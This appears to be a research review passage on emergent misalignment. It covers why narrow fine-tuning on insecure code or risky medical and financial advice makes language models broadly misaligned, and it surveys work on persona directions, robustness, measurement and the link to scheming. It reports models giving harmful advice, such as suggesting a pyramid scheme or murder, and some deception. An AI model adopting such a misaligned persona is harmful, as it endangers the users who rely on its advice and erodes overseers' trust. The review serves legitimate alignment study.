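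The experiment also does not show that weight decay selected the general solution. That solution has the lower training loss, so the loss gradient alone could explain the reversion. In Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, by contrast, weight decay selects between circuits that fit the training data equally well. Weight decay would also have had little time to act in the fine-tuning experiment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, recreated the rank-1 setup with a learning rate of 0.00002 and about 700 steps per training phase. At those settings, even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only 0.14% per phase.

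### Why the general solution has the lower loss

One commenter on the forum write-up was surprised that a general rule did better on medical questions than a rule made for them. Another pointed out that the KL penalty gives the narrow model a second objective, and we would expect that to raise its loss on the first. The difference in loss is therefore fairly weak evidence about simplicity. The penalty less directly explains why the narrow solution also needed a larger norm.

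Another explanation is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and sometimes gets this wrong. The training loss is logarithmic, so even rare mistakes can raise it a lot. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on most medical questions, but 0.05 on the one in twenty that it misclassifies as non-medical. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss is 0.199, almost twice as high.

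A skeptic in the same discussion replied that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The answer was that even slight doubt matters, because a model that is only 95% sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental must hedge, while the general model never needs to. If so, the narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question looks less medical, but the discussion includes no test of this.

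A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question is, so it has no gate of its own. The narrow version must rely on later layers to tell medical questions from others. In the previous section's calculation, the extra norm came from a new gate, but the extra norm of the narrow steering vector must have a different source.

In a 2025 talk on the same work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues said that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that nobody has shown they predict how a new model will generalize. A third measure, how much a change of a given norm affects predictions on pretraining text, also favored the general solution, but they called the idea behind it ill-defined. They had hypotheses about how pretraining produces such an efficient concept of misalignment, but ran no pretraining experiments.

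### Evidence for a persona that already exists

Several groups have looked for that concept inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026) found a "toxic persona" feature that controls the effect more strongly than any other they identified. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that training on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions.

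*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined a 14-billion-weight model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The main directions of difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

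The intervention also removed the narrow behavior the model was supposed to learn, so it did not separate that behavior from general misalignment. A related set of directions in the weights had about seven times the curvature of a random set. Curvature measures how quickly the loss changes as the weights move, so small movements in these directions have large effects. This fits the doubled KL divergence. However, Nadaf studied only one model.

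### Challenges to the effect's robustness

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. In most of the misaligned runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. In five of seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. The delay resembles grokking, but each run had only 43 steps. Even at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay would shrink a weight that received no gradient by only 0.4% in that time.

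Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about early stopping. In their 32-billion-weight model, performance on the task kept improving after misalignment began to rise.

On medical data, by contrast, all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without losing more than 10% of task performance. Some of the misalignment may not be broad generalization, because the test questions concerned harm and safety, which reckless medical advice also involves. But the result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow medical solution is hard to reach.

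Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found further support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which used risky financial advice as training data. They tried 29 learning rate schedules on one model and found no run that fitted the training data at least as well but behaved better elsewhere. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* examined whether low-rank adapters cause the misalignment by leaving too little room for a narrow rule. Misalignment persisted at high rank, though the results were noisy.

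Small details of the data can change the results. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice no longer affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that earlier work may overestimate how robust the effect is, but they do not claim that it is absent.

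The original difference between training on insecure code and training on harmless requests for such code may not hold everywhere either. In Nadaf's runs, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% were misaligned after training on the same code presented as educational.

The way misalignment is measured adds to the uncertainty. Betley and colleagues got their 20% rate on eight selected questions, but the rate on their 48 pre-registered questions was 6%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that rates also depend on the AI model used as judge and the threshold it applies. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

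### Is the effect surprising, or even general?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test question were from those for the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such consistent relationship when they told the original model to act evil.

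A linear model trained by gradient descent would behave much like the fine-tuned models, because training changes its output for a new input only to the extent that that input overlaps with the training inputs. A small weight change could therefore spread misbehavior without switching the model to a new persona.

Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice. Changing the format to code reduced misalignment by about half on average. The directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing one medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. There may be several general solutions, each tied to a format.

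Soligo answered a similar objection, that the effect might not be truly broad, by saying that this depends on how "broad" is defined. A model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin may go on to suggest a pyramid scheme or murdering a husband. These are all advice, but Soligo considers the change of subject significant. Soligo did not explain in this reply why the directions differ between formats.

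### How far a persona resembles a goal

A broad persona is like a goal in that a single internal change affects behavior in many situations. But a goal representation makes a model aim at an outcome, and these models mostly give harmful answers. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from learning the wrong goal. In their talk, Soligo and colleagues called it "obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive", although Betley's models were more likely to deceive in some tests.

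These models were not scheming, since the training data rewarded harmful answers and the models gave them openly. The general and narrow solutions also differed in loss, whereas a schemer and a well-intentioned model could have the same loss.

By analogy, the experiments might be evidence against scheming. If learning a general rule takes a smaller weight change than learning one limited to the training situations, training on helpful answers should tend to produce broad helpfulness. A commenter on the forum write-up suggested that this is why such training works so well. The analogy is weak, though, because a schemer's single long-term goal also applies in every situation.
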